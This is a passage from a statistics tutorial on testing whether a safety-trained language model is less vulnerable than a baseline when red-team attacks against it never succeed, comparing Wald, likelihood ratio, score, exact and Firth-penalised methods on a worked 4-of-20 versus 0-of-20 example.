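| Ohio voters, 2004 | none of 757 people voted | −6.43 | 31.49 | 0.84 |

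The basketball example from Kosmidis and Firth closely resembles a red-team result with no successful attacks. Their model estimates each team's strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games. A Wald test on the printed numbers gives no evidence that the Spurs were better than a team that had lost every game. In the Ohio data analyzed by Rusch and colleagues, the 757 people are the voters whose household party membership was unknown. The coefficient here is not especially large, and the dataset has 6,544 people, so a large sample does not rule out separation.

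R warns when fitted probabilities are numerically 0 or 1, but only if one comes within about 2 × 10^(−15) of either end. In the invented example, glm() would stop when the fitted rate was still around 10^(−9), so the warning would not appear. The warning can also be a false alarm. Rusch and colleagues show a psychiatric dataset that triggers it even though the data overlap and all the estimates are finite.

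A change of model can hide the symptoms almost completely. When Rusch and colleagues refitted the Lake Somerville data with a model of the log probability instead of the log odds, the fee's coefficient looked sound, at 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08 and a tiny p-value. But the model gave one fee payer an 80% chance of visiting when every fee payer had visited. The only clues were 25 iterations and 30 warnings, and R does not store those warnings with the fitted model, so a colleague who opened the saved results later would not see them.

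### Detecting separation with a linear program

With two arms and no other predictors, an analyst can see separation in the table of counts. With several predictors, separation may involve a combination of them that no simple table shows. The analyst can then test Albert and Anderson's conditions with a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints.

The version in Rusch and colleagues first reverses the sign of every failure's predictor vector. In the example, this gives four copies of (1, 0) from the baseline successes, 16 of (−1, 0) from the baseline failures and 20 of (−1, −1) from the safety-trained model. The program then searches for a direction (β₁, β₂), with each component between −1 and 1, whose dot product with each of these vectors is at least zero. Moving the coefficients in such a direction makes no attempt's outcome less likely under the model.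 Among the permitted directions, the program picks the one with the largest sum of these dot products.

The first two groups of vectors force β₁ to be zero, and the third then requires β₂ to be zero or negative. The total is −20·β₂, so the solution is (0, −1). A nonzero solution means separation, and because the second entry is the nonzero one, b is the infinite coefficient. A single successful attack on the safety-trained model would add the vector (1, 1), which would force β₂ to zero as well, and the result would indicate overlap. The result does not depend on any fitted coefficient or stopping rule.

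Two R packages can detect infinite coefficients. *detectseparation* (Kosmidis, Schumacher and Schwendinger, 2026) uses linear programs to identify them before the model is fitted. It can also refit a model with more and more iterations and check whether the standard errors keep growing. *divoRce*, by Rusch and colleagues, also handles outcomes with more than two categories and lists the observations responsible. It can calculate with exact fractions, which avoids mistaking a rounding error for a nonzero answer. The full diagnosis took about 35 minutes on a laptop for the Ohio model, while a quick check of another model on the same voters took less than half a second. For a pass-or-fail red-team test, *detectseparation* should be enough.

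Other programs use rules of thumb to detect separation. SAS looks for observations with a predicted probability of at least 0.95 after eight iterations, then checks whether the variances of the estimates exceed a fixed limit. According to its documentation, the check for quasi-complete separation, the kind that occurs when one model has no successful attacks, is less reliable than the check for complete separation.

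### Dropping the predictor

Analysts often respond to these symptoms by removing the predictor that causes them and refitting the regression. The new output looks normal, but in a two-arm comparison the removed predictor is the one that distinguishes the two models. Without it, the regression fits a single attack success rate of 10% to both, which assumes that the difference the analyst set out to test is zero.

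Removing a predictor also does harm when it is only a control variable. Rusch and colleagues advise against removal because it discards a highly predictive variable and biases the remaining coefficients. In the Ohio data, an analyst who trusted the p-value of 0.84 would drop the one category that perfectly predicts turnout, for almost 12% of the people in the dataset.

Stata makes a similar cut automatically. When it finds quasi-complete separation, it prints a note, drops the predictor and the perfectly predicted observations, and fits the model to the rest. In the example, it would drop all 20 attempts on the safety-trained model and fit the regression to the baseline alone.

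If the analyst keeps the predictor, only the attempts on the baseline determine the coefficients of any other terms, such as one for the language of the attack. Once b is minus infinity, the regression predicts that every attempt on the safety-trained model will fail, whatever the language, so those attempts don't affect the language coefficient even though the output reports a sample of 40.

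## Likelihood ratio and score tests

The Wald test fails here because it needs a finite estimate of b and its standard error. The likelihood ratio test and the score test use the same logistic regression but need neither. For 4 successes in 20 attempts against 0 in 20, the p-value is 0.014 from the likelihood ratio test and 0.035 from the score test.

### The likelihood ratio test

This test fits the regression twice, once with a separate attack success rate for each model and once with a single rate for both. The statistic is twice the gap between the two log-likelihoods. With separate rates, the log-likelihood has a ceiling of −10.008, and the test needs only the height of that ceiling. With a single rate, the best fit is the pooled rate of 4 in 40, or 10%, and the log-likelihood is

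4·log 0.1 + 36·log 0.9 = −13.003.

The likelihood ratio statistic is 2 × (13.003 − 10.008), or 5.99, so the observed result is about 20 times as probable if the two models had success rates of 20% and 0% as it is if both had a rate of 10%.

Separate rates always fit at least as well as a single rate, even if the two models are equally vulnerable, so the analyst has to know how much better they would fit by chance alone. Under Wilks' theorem (1938), the likelihood ratio statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, when the samples are large and there is no true difference. The statistic then has about a 5% chance of being 3.84 or more and a 1.4% chance of being 5.99 or more.

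R's glm() output includes the deviances needed to calculate the likelihood ratio statistic, even when its Wald p-value is 0.996. With one row per attempt, the null deviance is 26.01 and the residual deviance is 20.02, so the statistic is the difference, 5.99.

Unlike the Wald test, the likelihood ratio test also distinguishes weak evidence from strong. If 18 attacks instead of 4 had succeeded against the baseline, the statistic would be 42.0 and the p-value about one in 11 billion.

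### The score test

The score test fits only the regression with a single rate, then measures the slope of the log-likelihood at b = 0, which represents no difference. A steep slope means that changing b slightly would improve the fit a lot.

At the pooled rate of 10%, each model should have two successful attacks. The slope in the direction of b is the observed number of successes on the safety-trained model minus the expected number, or 0 − 2 = −2. Its variance, allowing for the fact that the pooled rate comes from the same data, is

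(20 × 20/40) × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

The statistic is (−2)²/0.9, or 4.44, and the same chi-squared distribution gives a p-value of 0.035. With two arms and no other predictors, this is Pearson's chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the four cells of the table: 4/2 + 4/2 + 4/18 + 4/18 = 4.44.

R's chisq.test() returns a different statistic for this table, 2.5, with a p-value of 0.11, because it applies a continuity correction to two-by-two tables by default. To get the score test, an analyst has to turn the correction off.

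The score test does not use the infinite estimate of b. It requires only that the pooled rate be strictly between 0% and 100%, so at least one attack must succeed and at least one must fail across the two models combined. If no attack succeeds against either model, the slope and its variance are both zero and the test is undefined.

### An upper limit on the odds ratio

The likelihood ratio test can also check odds ratios other than 1. The analyst fixes b at the logarithm of a candidate ratio, refits a, and compares the log-likelihood with the ceiling of −10.008. The 95% interval contains every ratio whose statistic is below 3.84.

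| Candidate odds ratio | Fitted baseline rate | Fitted safety-trained rate | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 5.99 | 0.014 |
| 0.54 | 12.7% | 7.3% | 3.84 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 2.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 2.1% | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| approaching 0 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 0 | 1 |

The upper limit on the ratio is about 0.54. The lower limit is zero, because the fit keeps improving as the ratio shrinks and the test never rejects a ratio for being too small. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (Eck and Geyer, 2018) describes this situation as inherently one-sided, because the data lie at the edge of what was possible and can only limit how far the true value is from that edge. An analyst who had planned a one-sided 95% limit from the start would use a cutoff of 2.71 instead of 3.84 and get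 an upper limit of 0.34.

Inverting the score test in the same way gives an upper limit of 0.85 on the odds ratio, so safety training may have cut the odds of a successful attack by only 15%. The upper limit from the likelihood ratio test implies a reduction of almost half or more.

Software can get these limits badly wrong. R's confint() searches for them in steps scaled to the Wald standard error, which is meaningless here. That probably explains the lower limit of −25.6 that Rusch and colleagues obtained for the Lake Somerville user fee. A coefficient that low would mean that fee payers almost never visit, but every fee payer did. The missing upper limit is harmless because the true one is infinite. Analysts can avoid the problem by fixing b with an offset in R and searching for the value at which the log-likelihood has dropped by 1.92.

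### How the tests perform in simulations

Rainey (2023), in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, argues that researchers who meet separation can test for an effect before using the penalised or Bayesian estimates they often turn to first. Those estimates depend on the choice of penalty or prior. Rainey also points out that a precisely fitted Wald test never rejects the hypothesis of no effect when the data are separated, so its power (the chance that it detects a real effect) cannot exceed the chance of a sample without separation. In red teaming, if the safety-trained model's true attack success rate is 0.1%, 98% of tests with 20 attempts will show no successes, so the Wald test can detect the improvement at most 2% of the time.

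To compare the tests, Rainey built 150 artificial scenarios. Each had 50, 100 or 1,000 observations, of which between 5 and 100 belonged to the group that might cause separation. The scenarios varied in how common the outcome was and had up to six control variables. Rainey kept only those in which at least 30% of samples showed separation for at least one effect size. For each effect size in each scenario, Rainey simulated 2,500 datasets and calculated how often each test rejected the hypothesis of no effect at the 5% level.

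| Test | Rejections with no true effect | Power as the true effect grows |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 2% to 5% | falls once the coefficient is beyond about 2 or 3 in size |
| Likelihood ratio | about 2.5% to 10% | rises quickly, slightly ahead of the score test |
| Score | about 5% | rises quickly |

The Wald test's problem is therefore low power, not false alarms. The likelihood ratio test detects slightly more real effects, but in some scenarios, mostly where separation was fairly unlikely, it rejected a true hypothesis of no effect twice as often as it should. The score test's false alarm rate stayed close to 5% throughout.

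Rainey also applied the Wald test to penalised estimates, which come from multiplying the likelihood by a term that discourages extreme values. With Firth's penalty, the test rejected a true hypothesis of no effect at least 25% of the time in many scenarios. With a penalty based on the Cauchy distribution, it did so about 2% of the time, but it missed more real effects than the likelihood ratio and score tests did.

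Real data show how much the choice can matter. In an earlier study, Barrilleaux and Rainey had asked why some US governors opposed the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. No Democratic governor opposed it, so party membership separated the data. The tests of whether Democrats were less likely to oppose the expansion gave these p-values:

| Test | p-value |
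|---|---|
| Wald | 0.995 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.003 |
| Score | 0.009 |
| Wald with Firth's penalty | 0.060 |
| Wald with Cauchy penalty | 0.038 |

For a published regression table, Rainey recommends printing the estimate as plus or minus infinity, omitting its standard error, replacing the Wald p-value with a clearly labelled likelihood ratio p-value, and putting the score p-value in a note. Wald p-values for the other predictors can stay, because in the simulations they differed from the likelihood ratio p-values by less than 0.01 on average. Rainey regards the tests as a supplement to penalised or Bayesian estimates, since a p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect.

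The advice about coding also applies to red teaming, so the safety-trained model should have x = 1, as it does here. The intercept a then describes the baseline and stays finite at −1.39. If the baseline had x = 1, the intercept would be minus infinity and b would be plus infinity. The two tests would give the same p-values under either coding.

### Does standard theory fail under separation?

Rusch and colleagues seem to contradict Rainey. They warn that under separation the standard large-sample theory for the likelihood ratio statistic no longer applies, even though software computes the log-likelihood almost correctly. If so, the statistic of 5.99 in the example would be right, but there would be no basis for converting it to a p-value of 0.014.

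They credit the point to the statistician Charles Geyer, but his claim is narrower. In *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (2009), he says that Wilks' theorem fails when the null model has no finite maximum likelihood estimate. The null model is the regression without the effect under test. In the example, its only coefficient is the log odds of the pooled rate, which has a finite estimate of −2.20. The infinite estimate appears only in the regression with separate rates.

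Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, uses the ordinary test in this situation. In one example with eight observations, the four with low values of a predictor all fail and the four with high values all succeed. The data are completely separated, but the estimate under the null model is finite because half the outcomes are successes. Geyer compares the statistic of 11.09 with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and gets a p-value of 0.00087.

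The accuracy of the chi-squared approximation depends on the null model, because Wilks' theorem describes how the likelihood ratio statistic would vary over repeated samples if both language models had the same true attack success rate. If that rate were 10%, at least one language model would show no successes in about 23% of tests with 20 attempts each. The chi-squared distribution approximates the statistic's distribution over all possible tests, with and without zeros, so a zero in the actual test does not invalidate the approximation. With more attempts at the same true rate, zeros would become rare and the approximation would improve.

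An infinite estimate in the null model is a problem because the fitted null model then predicts some outcomes with certainty, and those outcomes provide none of the random variation that the theorem relies on. In red teaming, this happens when no attack succeeds against either model, or when the regression has a term for each category of harm and one category has no successes on either model.

Geyer's remedy, which he credits to the statistician Stephen Fienberg, is to remove the observations that the null model predicts with certainty, fit both regressions to the rest, and recount the degrees of freedom. Suppose an analyst tests whether safety training made a difference in any of ten harm categories, using one extra coefficient per category, and attacks succeeded in only three. Software would normally count ten degrees of freedom, but only three remain after the correction. A statistic of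 9 would then give a p-value of 0.029 instead of 0.53. In Geyer's example, a table of 128 counts, the larger regression adds 35 coefficients, but the corrected test has 31 degrees of freedom.

Rainey's simulations barely cover this case. They include only scenarios in which at least 99.9% of samples contain both successes and failures. Without control variables, any such sample gives the null model a finite estimate. The two papers are therefore compatible, and the warning in Rusch and colleagues is too broad. Before using either test with control variables, an analyst should run the linear program for separation on both the null model and the full regression.

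Confidence intervals need a larger change than tests do. The method in Geyer's lecture notes bounds the zero arm's rate using the probability that every attack fails, bounds the baseline's rate separately using the likelihood, and then finds the most extreme odds ratio within those bounds. In the example, this occurs at a baseline rate of 5.5% and a safety-trained rate of 16.8%, which gives an upper limit of about 3.5. The interval includes 1, although both tests reject 1 at the 5% level, because it allows both rates to take their least favourable values at once. For the odds ratio alone, the likelihood ratio limit of 0.54 is more informative, provided the chi-squared approximation is accurate enough.

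### The chi-squared approximation in small samples

A finite null model makes the approximation valid in large samples, but it may still be inaccurate with 20 attempts per model. Geyer also warns that the approximation can be bad when the data are close to the point where the null model would break down. Four successes in 40 attempts are close to that point.

His suggested fallback is a parametric bootstrap. Unlike the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed attempts, it simulates new data from the fitted null model, here two sets of 20 attempts with a success rate of 10%, and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed one. With two arms, the binomial formula gives the answer without simulation:

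| Test | Statistic | Chi-squared p-value | Parametric bootstrap p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 5.99 | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| Score | 4.44 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

Most of the disagreement between the two tests comes from the approximation, which made the likelihood ratio p-value less than half what it should have been but left the score p-value about right.

The chi-squared approximation has a much larger error for Geyer's eight observations. If the predictor had no effect, the four successes could fall among the eight observations in 70 equally likely ways, and only two of these would separate successes from failures perfectly, one in each direction. The probability of perfect separation is therefore 2.9%, more than 30 times the chi-squared p-value of 0.00087.

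The approximation can also fail without separation. Martin, Witten and Willis (2019), in *Modeling microbial abundances and dysbiosis with beta-binomial regression*, compared counts of microbes between two groups of soil samples. Like Rainey, they recommend the likelihood ratio test when a microbe is missing from every sample in one group. But in simulations with ten samples in total, and with counts high enough that a group of all zeros would be very rare, both the Wald and likelihood ratio tests gave p-values that were too small. The parametric bootstrap corrected this, and with 30 samples all the tests performed well. The figure of 30 does not carry over to red teaming, because each soil sample contained thousands of counts, while each attack attempt gives a single yes or no.

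Rainey prefers the likelihood ratio p-value as the main result because it has slightly more power. For a small red-team test, the score p-value is the better choice, because falsely claiming that safety training worked is usually a worse mistake than missing an improvement. The bootstrap p-value is a useful check on both, but it assumes that the shared rate is exactly 10%, and four successes in 40 attempts are too few to establish that.

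## Exact tests and how many baseline successes are needed

Exact tests avoid the parametric bootstrap's assumption that the shared success rate is exactly 10%. Fisher's test removes the rate from the calculation by fixing the total number of successes. Unconditional tests, such as Barnard's and Boschloo's, fix only the number of attempts on each model and use whichever shared rate makes the p-value largest. For 4 successes in 20 attempts against 0 in 20, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.106, while unconditional tests give p-values from 0.039 to 0.154.

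### Fisher's test and the mid-p version

Suppose the two models are equally vulnerable and exactly four of the 40 attempts succeed. The four successes are then equally likely to be any four of the 40 attempts. There are C(40,4) = 91,390 ways to choose them, and in C(20,4) = 4,845 of these, all four are against the baseline model. The probability of that outcome is 4,845/91,390, or 0.053. It doesn't depend on the shared success rate p, because every arrangement of four successes and 36 failures has the same probability, p⁴(1 − p)³⁶.

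| Successes on the baseline | Successes on the safety-trained model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 24.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 39.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 24.9% |
| 0 | 4 | 5.3% |

The one-sided p-value is 0.053. An analyst who would also have reported a result in the other direction needs the two-sided p-value, which is 0.106.

When the arms differ in size, the two ends of the distribution have different probabilities, and programs compute the two-sided p-value differently. R's fisher.test() adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more probable than the observed one. Other analysts double the one-sided p-value, as *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (Yates, 1984) recommends. Doubling is better for a safety comparison because half the result is a valid one-sided p-value for the claim that the new model is safer.

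The mid-p version adds half the probability of the observed table to the full probability of any more extreme tables. With four successes in total, no table is more extreme than four against none, so the one-sided mid-p value is 0.0265 and the two-sided value is 0.053. The halving makes p-values less conservative on average, but it no longer guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays below 5%.

### Unconditional tests

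An unconditional test considers all 441 possible results of 20 attempts on each model, whatever their totals. It ranks them by how strongly they suggest a difference. For a given shared rate, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all results that rank at least as high as the observed one, then repeats this for every shared rate and reports the largest sum. With the score statistic as the ranking, the sums are:

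| Shared true rate | Chance of a result at least as extreme |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 13% | 3.7% |
| 25% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 3.9% |

The p-value is therefore 0.039. It comes from the worst case, a shared rate of 50%, which is implausible here because 40 attempts at that rate would produce four or fewer successes only about once in 11 million tests. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) describes a remedy proposed by Berger and Boos. The analyst searches only the shared rates inside a very wide confidence interval, then adds the chance that the interval misses the true rate to the resulting p-value. With a 99.99% interval, the p-value in the example falls to 0.037. The reduction is sometimes larger, as in an example from a lecture by Lydersen (2018), *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*, where the p-value fell from 0.082 to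 0.0499.

The ranking matters much more than the adjustment does:

| Ranking of the possible results | p-value | Worst-case shared rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score statistic | 0.039 | 50% |
| Fisher's one-sided mid-p value | 0.0498 | 17% |
| Fisher's p-value (Boschloo's test) | 0.061 | 36% |
| Difference in observed rates, with ties broken | 0.154 | 50% |

Most of the disagreement among the top three comes from a few results close to the observed one. For example, six successes against one has a score statistic of 4.33, just below the 4.44 for four against none, so the score ranking leaves it out. But its Fisher p-value is 0.091, smaller than the 0.106 for four against none, so Boschloo's test counts it as more extreme. Ranking by the difference does worst because it treats every gap of five or more successes as more extreme than four against none, and such gaps are common at a shared rate of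 50%.

"Barnard's test" can mean any unconditional exact test or the specific one Barnard called CSM. The CSM test builds its ranking one result at a time, each time adding the result that keeps the p-value lowest. The CSM test had the highest average power in a large comparison that Fay and Hunsberger review, but it is slow to compute. They favour the mid-p ranking for general use. For the difference in rates, they also accept the difference ranking with ties broken, but the invented example shows that this ranking is a poor choice when one arm has no successes.

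A poor ranking of the possible outcomes can remove almost all of a test's power, even when neither arm has zero successes. With 20 observations per arm and true rates of 40% and 80%, Fay and Hunsberger calculate a power of 73% when outcomes are ranked by score or mid-p, and about 1% when they are ranked by the estimated odds ratio.

### Should the total be fixed?

Statisticians have argued about this since 1945, when George Barnard considered an experiment with three attempts per arm, in which all three succeed in one arm and none succeed in the other. If the total number of successes is fixed at three, the chance of this result is 1 in 20. If the total is not fixed, the chance is p³(1 − p)³, where p is the success rate in both arms, and this is never more than 1 in 64. Yates, who had worked on the test with Fisher in the 1930s, points out that the two answers differ by a factor of 20/64,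 which is the chance of exactly three successes in six attempts at a rate of 50%. The dispute is about whether the p-value should include this factor.

Yates defends Fisher's answer with an argument about betting. Suppose two samples of five each have a success rate of 50%. The chance that sample A has at least three more successes than sample B is 5.5%, so fair odds against it are about 17 to 1. If the total number of successes is known, the chance is 10.3% for a total of five, 8.3% for three or seven, 2.4% for four or six, and zero for any other total. A gambler who knows the total and bets only when it is three, five or seven will win money from an opponent who always offers 17 to 1. By the same reasoning, an analyst who knows that four attacks succeeded in total should use the probabilities for a total of four.

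He also argues from random assignment. In a vaccine trial, some number of participants would fall ill without protection. If the vaccine does nothing, that number stays the same however the researchers divide the participants, so the total is fixed. The total is also fixed in a red-team test if testers assign each prompt to one model at random and the prompt alone determines success, but not if the model's sampling makes success partly random. Testers who send the same prompts to both models need a paired test.

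Critics of conditioning reply that testers choose the number of attempts, not the number of successes, and that the total number of successes carries some information about the difference. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* cites an information loss of up to 26% from conditioning on that total, while Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, find that the loss is often close to zero. Barnard himself adopted Fisher's view in 1949.

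Choi and colleagues attribute most of the problem to discreteness, meaning that only a few different results are possible. With 20 attempts per model and four successes in total, Fisher's two-sided p-value can only be 0.106, 0.605 or 1, so no split of the successes can reach the 5% level. If both models had a true success rate of 10%, 63% of such comparisons would have four successes or fewer. Overall, Fisher's test would falsely find a difference in only 1.2% of comparisons instead of 5%, which is why statisticians call it conservative.

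Yates does not consider this a defect. He would report the p-value instead of comparing it with 5%, and he would label a test with too few successes "No verdict". That is sound advice for interpreting a single result. But a developer who has to fix a rule in advance for many comparisons has more reason to care how often the rule is wrong across all possible totals, and an unconditional test has a false-positive rate closer to the permitted 5%.

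### False alarms and power in published comparisons

Hasselblad and Lokhnygina (2007), in *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials*, calculated exact false alarm rates for five tests at a nominal level of 5%. These are the highest rates they found for two of them over all shared rates:

| Attempts per arm | Fisher | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.3% | below 5% |
| 50 | below 3.5% | 5.7% |
| 100 | below 4.0% | 5.6% |

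Even with 100 attempts per arm, the false-positive rate of Fisher's test stays below the nominal 5%. The uncorrected chi-squared test, which is the score test, can exceed 5%, but none of the five tests went above 6.5% with 25 attempts per arm. D'Agostino et al. (1988), in *The Appropriateness of Some Common Procedures*, considered the chi-squared test safe enough to recommend in small samples and called Fisher's test extremely conservative.

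Hasselblad and Lokhnygina also report that the false alarm rate of Barnard's test can slightly exceed 5%, which they attribute to the normal approximation used to rank the results. The approximation cannot be the cause, because the p-value is the largest probability over all success rates the two models could share. This keeps the false alarm rate within 5% for any fixed ranking, as Fay and Hunsberger note. The excess more likely comes from the software's numerical search for that largest probability.

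Small samples often leave the tests on different sides of 5%. In the table, the unconditional tests rank results by a score-type statistic:

| Data | Fisher | Mid-p | Unconditional | Uncorrected chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in shock, 4 of 15 against 10 of 15 | 0.066 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| Survival after cardiac arrest, 1 of 34 against 7 of 34 | 0.054 | – | 0.028 | – |
| Textbook example, 1 of 10 against 5 of 10 | 0.141 | 0.076 | – | 0.051 |

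The shock patients come from a pilot study of the drug L-NAME that Hasselblad and Lokhnygina discuss. The pilot's investigators reported the smallest p-value, 0.028, without naming the test. A later trial of the drug found no evidence of an effect. One failed follow-up does not show which test was right, but it illustrates how little a p-value just under 5% establishes.

According to Fay and Hunsberger's review, Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009) recommended Boschloo's test or an unconditional version of the chi-squared test, and considered mid-p a good approximation to Boschloo's. For the example, the unconditional test with the score ranking is a sensible default, because it keeps the score test's ordering and guarantees a limit on the false-positive rate. Fay and Hunsberger object that this ranking can change with the size of the difference being tested, which makes confidence intervals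 behave oddly, but this does not affect a test of no difference. The analyst still has to choose the ranking before seeing the data, because the alternatives give p-values so close to 5%.

### The minimum number of baseline successes

Analysts can work out in advance how many baseline successes a test will need if the other model has none. Suppose each model gets n attempts and the baseline has k successes.

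For Fisher's test, the chance that all k successes fall on the baseline is

(n/2n) × ((n − 1)/(2n − 1)) × … × ((n − k + 1)/(2n − k + 1)).

When n is much larger than k, each factor is close to one half, so the two-sided p-value approaches 2 · 2^(−k), as if a fair coin toss had assigned each success to one of the two models. Halving this gives the mid-p value, 2^(−k).

The score statistic is 2nk/(2n − k), which approaches k as n grows. For the likelihood ratio statistic, the baseline's fitted rate is k/n if the two models have separate rates and k/2n if they share one. Each success is therefore twice as probable with separate rates, which contributes a factor of 2^k to the likelihood ratio. The contributions of the failures cancel as n grows, so the statistic approaches twice the logarithm of 2^k, or 2k · ln 2.

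| Baseline successes, none on the other model | Fisher | Mid-p | Score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.083 | **0.041** |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | **0.046** | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.063 | **0.031** | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 6 | **0.031** | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

For large equal arms, significance at the 5% level requires six baseline successes with Fisher's test, five with mid-p, four with the score test and three with the likelihood ratio test. The number of attempts has little effect at this size, so three successes in 2,000 attempts against none in 2,000 give almost the same p-values as three in 200 against none in 200. Small arms can require slightly fewer successes. Fisher's test needs only five if each model gets between 6 and 24 attempts.

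Each test needs a minimum number of baseline successes, so the number of attempts required depends on how vulnerable the baseline is. If attacks on the baseline have a true success rate of 20% and no attack ever breaks the safety-trained model, 20 attempts per model give Fisher's test a 37% chance of reaching significance, the score test 59% and the likelihood ratio test 79%. For a chance of at least 80%, the tests need 39, 27 and 21 attempts per model, respectively. With a baseline rate of 2%, they need roughly ten times as many.

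### Are three successes enough?

The likelihood ratio test needs the fewest baseline successes, but its threshold of three seems too low. If two equally vulnerable models have three successes between them, all three will fall on the same model by chance a quarter of the time (2 × 1/8), yet the test gives a p-value of 0.041.

Anyone who accepts Yates's argument for fixing the total will take 25% as the relevant error rate and disregard the result. If the total is random, the objection is weaker, because many tests of equally vulnerable models produce totals at which the likelihood ratio test seldom or never rejects. Its false alarm rate is then an average over all totals. For large equal arms and rare successes, the averages are:

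| Expected successes, both models together | Fisher | Score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 4.3% | 7.1% |

The likelihood ratio test's false alarm rate peaks at just under 10%, when the expected number of successes across both models is about four. This agrees with the upper end of the range in Rainey's simulations. According to *Likelihood Ratio Test and the Evidential Approach for 2 × 2 Tables*, the test gives more false alarms than the chi-squared test but misses fewer effects, especially when success rates are below 10% or above 90%.

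So the true error rate is about twice the nominal one, not five times, but that is still too high for a claim that safety training worked. An unconditional exact test that ranks results by the likelihood ratio statistic gives a p-value of about 0.09 for three successes against none. Three successes are therefore not enough when both models face the same number of attacks, whether or not the test conditions on the total number of successes.

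### Unequal arms

Testers can lower the requirement by giving one model more attempts. Yates considered a vaccine that protects perfectly, tested on five vaccinated people in a population where 80% are susceptible. With five unvaccinated controls, 22% of trials reach a one-sided p-value below 0.01; with ten, 74% do.

Extra attempts on the safety-trained model can lower the p-value more than extra attempts on the baseline. Suppose the results are 4 of 20 against 0 of 20, and testers had planned 20 more attempts on one model. If they go to the baseline and four succeed, the result is 8 of 40 against 0 of 20, and doubling Fisher's one-sided p-value gives 0.060. If they go to the safety-trained model and all fail, the result is 4 of 20 against 0 of 40, and the same calculation gives 0.020. These failed attempts also tighten the upper bound on the safety-trained model's rate.

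If the safety-trained model gets r times as many attempts as the baseline and none succeeds, Fisher's doubled p-value approaches 2/(1 + r)^k in large samples, where k is the number of baseline successes. Twice as many attempts reduce the number of baseline successes needed from six to four, and four times as many reduce it to three. But all the extra attempts must fail too. If the safety-trained model's true attack success rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no successes is 82% in 20 attempts but only 45% in 80.

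An additional clean attempt can raise the p-value of an unconditional test. Fay and Hunsberger give an example with 5 successes in 9 attempts against 7 in 7, where one such test has a p-value of 0.0496. If the second arm instead has 8 successes in 8 attempts, the p-value rises to 0.0510. The extra observation changes the set of possible results and their ranking, which can outweigh the evidence it adds. Testers who plan to use an unconditional test should therefore calculate its power for the exact arm sizes they intend to use.

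## Penalised likelihood and prior distributions

Likelihood ratio, score and exact tests help an analyst decide whether two models differ, but they give no usable estimate of the size of the difference. For 4 successes in 20 attempts against 0 in 20, the maximum likelihood estimate of the odds ratio is zero, but 20 failed attacks are not enough to show that a model is unbreakable. Penalised likelihood, which discourages extreme values, produces a finite estimate. It also keeps a regression usable when the analyst adds terms for attack type or language. However, part of the estimate then comes from the penalty, and that part is large when one model has no successful attacks.

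### Firth's penalty and the half-counts

In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed maximizing

ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ · log|I(β)|,

where ℓ is the ordinary log-likelihood, I(β) is the information matrix and the bars denote its determinant. His aim was to reduce bias, not to deal with zeros. In small samples, logistic regression tends to put coefficients too far from zero. For the log odds of a single arm with true rate p, the leading term of this bias is (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)). At a rate of 20% it is −0.094 with 20 attempts and −0.019 with 100. Firth's penalty removes this leading term, and the bias that remains shrinks faster as the sample grows.

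The penalised estimate is also the peak of the Bayesian posterior under the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to √|I(β)|. On the rate scale, this density rises to infinity near 0%. On the log odds scale, it falls away at the extremes, because a unit of log odds far from zero covers only a tiny range of rates, and this keeps the estimate finite.

For two arms, the penalty has a simple form. Let w₀ and w₁ be the information, np(1 − p), from the baseline and the safety-trained model. The information matrix then has w₀ + w₁ in its top left corner and w₁ in the other three places. Its determinant is (w₀ + w₁)w₁ − w₁², or w₀w₁, so the penalty is

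½·log p₀ + ½·log(1 − p₀) + ½·log p₁ + ½·log(1 − p₁) + a constant.

The ordinary log-likelihood is 4·log p₀ + 16·log(1 − p₀) + 20·log(1 − p₁). Adding the penalty raises each of the four counts by one half, including the count of zero. Firth's method therefore gives the same estimate as ordinary logistic regression after adding half a success and half a failure to each arm:

| | Successes | Failures | Fitted rate | Odds |
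|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 4.5 | 16.5 | 21.4% | 0.273 |
| Safety-trained model | 0.5 | 20.5 | 2.4% | 0.024 |

The odds ratio is 0.089, which means that safety training cut the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 11.

The bias correction works poorly when the expected number of successes is very small. For a model with a true success rate of 1%, the half-count log odds from 20 attempts average −3.49 over repeated samples, compared with a true value of −4.60. That average corresponds to odds about three times the true odds.

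### Two p-values from one fit

The penalised estimate is finite, so the Wald test works again, though imperfectly. The coefficient is −2.41 with a standard error of 1.56, which gives a p-value of 0.12 and a 95% interval for the odds ratio from 0.004 to 1.9.

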